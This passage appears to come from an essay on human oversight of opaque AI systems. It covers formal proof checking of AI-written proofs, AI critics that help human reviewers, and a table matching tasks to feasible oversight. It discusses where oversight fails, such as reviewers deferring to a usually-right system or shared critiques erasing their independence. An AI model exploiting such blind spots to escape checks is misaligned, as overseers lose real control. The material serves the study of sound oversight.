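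Checklists may be overrated, since a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. An employer could run a planted-error test with 200 applications in a few days and would learn more from it than from a training certificate. Langer and colleagues warn that without a concrete standard, companies could justify almost any arrangement after the fact as the best possible one. The draft European standard on oversight could prevent this if the final version specifies what overseers have to achieve.

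### Outputs that a program can check

In some fields, people don't need to trust or understand the model because a separate program can check its work. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries of reusable code. Anthropic carried out the project with the company Theorem and announced it in October 2026.

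In formal verification, someone first states in a formal language what a program must or must not do. The model then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets the statement, and a small program called a proof checker tests every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if the model makes things up, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports on a project that produced 180 million lines of proof. No person could read that much, but the checker makes reading it unnecessary.

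People do have to read what the proofs establish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists their limits. The proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries and show that these programs finish without crashing or misusing memory. They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system. They don't show that a library does what its users want, so a calendar library that gave every date as 1 January could pass.

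A proof also doesn't guarantee that software outside its scope is correct. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fed large numbers of unusual inputs to a version of the compression library zlib that had been proved correct. This exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that the proved program needs to run.

Nobody can write a comparable statement for the score of 62, because "this applicant would do the job badly" has no formal definition and no program could check it on the day of the decision. A seller could prove narrower things about the code around the model, for example that it always removes names before the application reaches the model. Such a proof would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the score is right.

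### AI critics

Many outputs are too informal to prove correct, but a person could check them if shown where to look. A *critic* is an AI model that reads an output and lists possible faults for a human reviewer. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an early experiment in which people found about 50 percent more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's critiques.

People may also be able to review answers that they couldn't have produced. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) used questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, among others. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, got 46 percent of the mathematics questions right, more than the human participants did. People were right 53 percent of the time when they assessed its answers and 56 percent when they assessed its critiques. Because the model got more than half the questions wrong, reviewers had many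 errors to find, so the advantage of reviewing over answering could shrink with a better model.

Other results are less encouraging. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the critic alone. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people checked long answers from GPT-4 by doing research online, and one group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to do it. The paper concludes that it is hard to give people meaningful help once they have seen the output of a system they know is usually right.

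Giving several reviewers the same AI critique can also remove the independence that makes it useful to have more than one. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper based on the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who had no shared critique, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have been informative, or it may have steered all four people to the same points, and four ratings are too few to tell which. One of the four, who also consulted the paper itself, worried that the critique could be biased.

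The critic is as opaque as the model it criticises. This matters little when people can check the criticism. If the criticism is that the system overlooked a driving licence on page two of the CV, the recruiter can turn to page two. Opacity matters much more for faults that the critic doesn't mention, because a recruiter may take a short list of faults as a sign that the rest is fine. A critic built on the same model as the screening system could easily miss the same faults. And if the criticism is only that a score of 62 seems too low, the recruiter has a second judgement that nobody can explain.

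### Which tasks people can oversee

What an overseer of an opaque model can do depends largely on what anyone can find out about its outputs.

| What people can find out | Examples | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Whether this output is right | A court citation, a proof, a claim that an applicant has no licence | Check it, or have a program check it |
| How often such outputs are right | Signs of cancer on a mammogram, the risk that a borrower won't repay | Test the system, refer doubtful cases, measure the overseers with planted errors |
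| Neither | Whether a prisoner who was refused parole would have reoffended, which of two artists deserves a grant | Disputed |

Hiring belongs in more than one row. The recruiter can check factual claims directly, and the employer can test how well the scores predict the work of the people it hires. The employer normally doesn't learn how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

Some would say that organisations shouldn't use opaque systems where neither kind of check is possible. Without such a check, nobody can distinguish a good system from one that produces arbitrary scores with persuasive reasons, or measure whether the overseer improves the results. The EDPS argues that human oversight can't make up for a defective system. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight may sometimes be beyond what people can do, and warn that it can then create an illusion of control.

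The counterargument is that people's own decisions in these cases are just as untested. If a parole board stops using a risk score, it relies on its members' judgment, and nobody knows how often they were wrong about the prisoners they kept in. Researchers can at least test a system by changing one fact in each of a thousand files and seeing whether the scores change, which they can't do with a board member.

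This is a good reason to study such systems, but a weaker reason to let them influence decisions, because a faulty system can repeat the same mistake in every case, while board members make different mistakes. The objection is weaker when the system can only help people, for example by suggesting that a recruiter take a second look at applicants who would otherwise be rejected.

An organisation can sometimes find a way to test a task that it could not otherwise test. For example, an employer can give a work test to a random sample of rejected applicants, but a parole board could hardly release prisoners at random to check a risk score.
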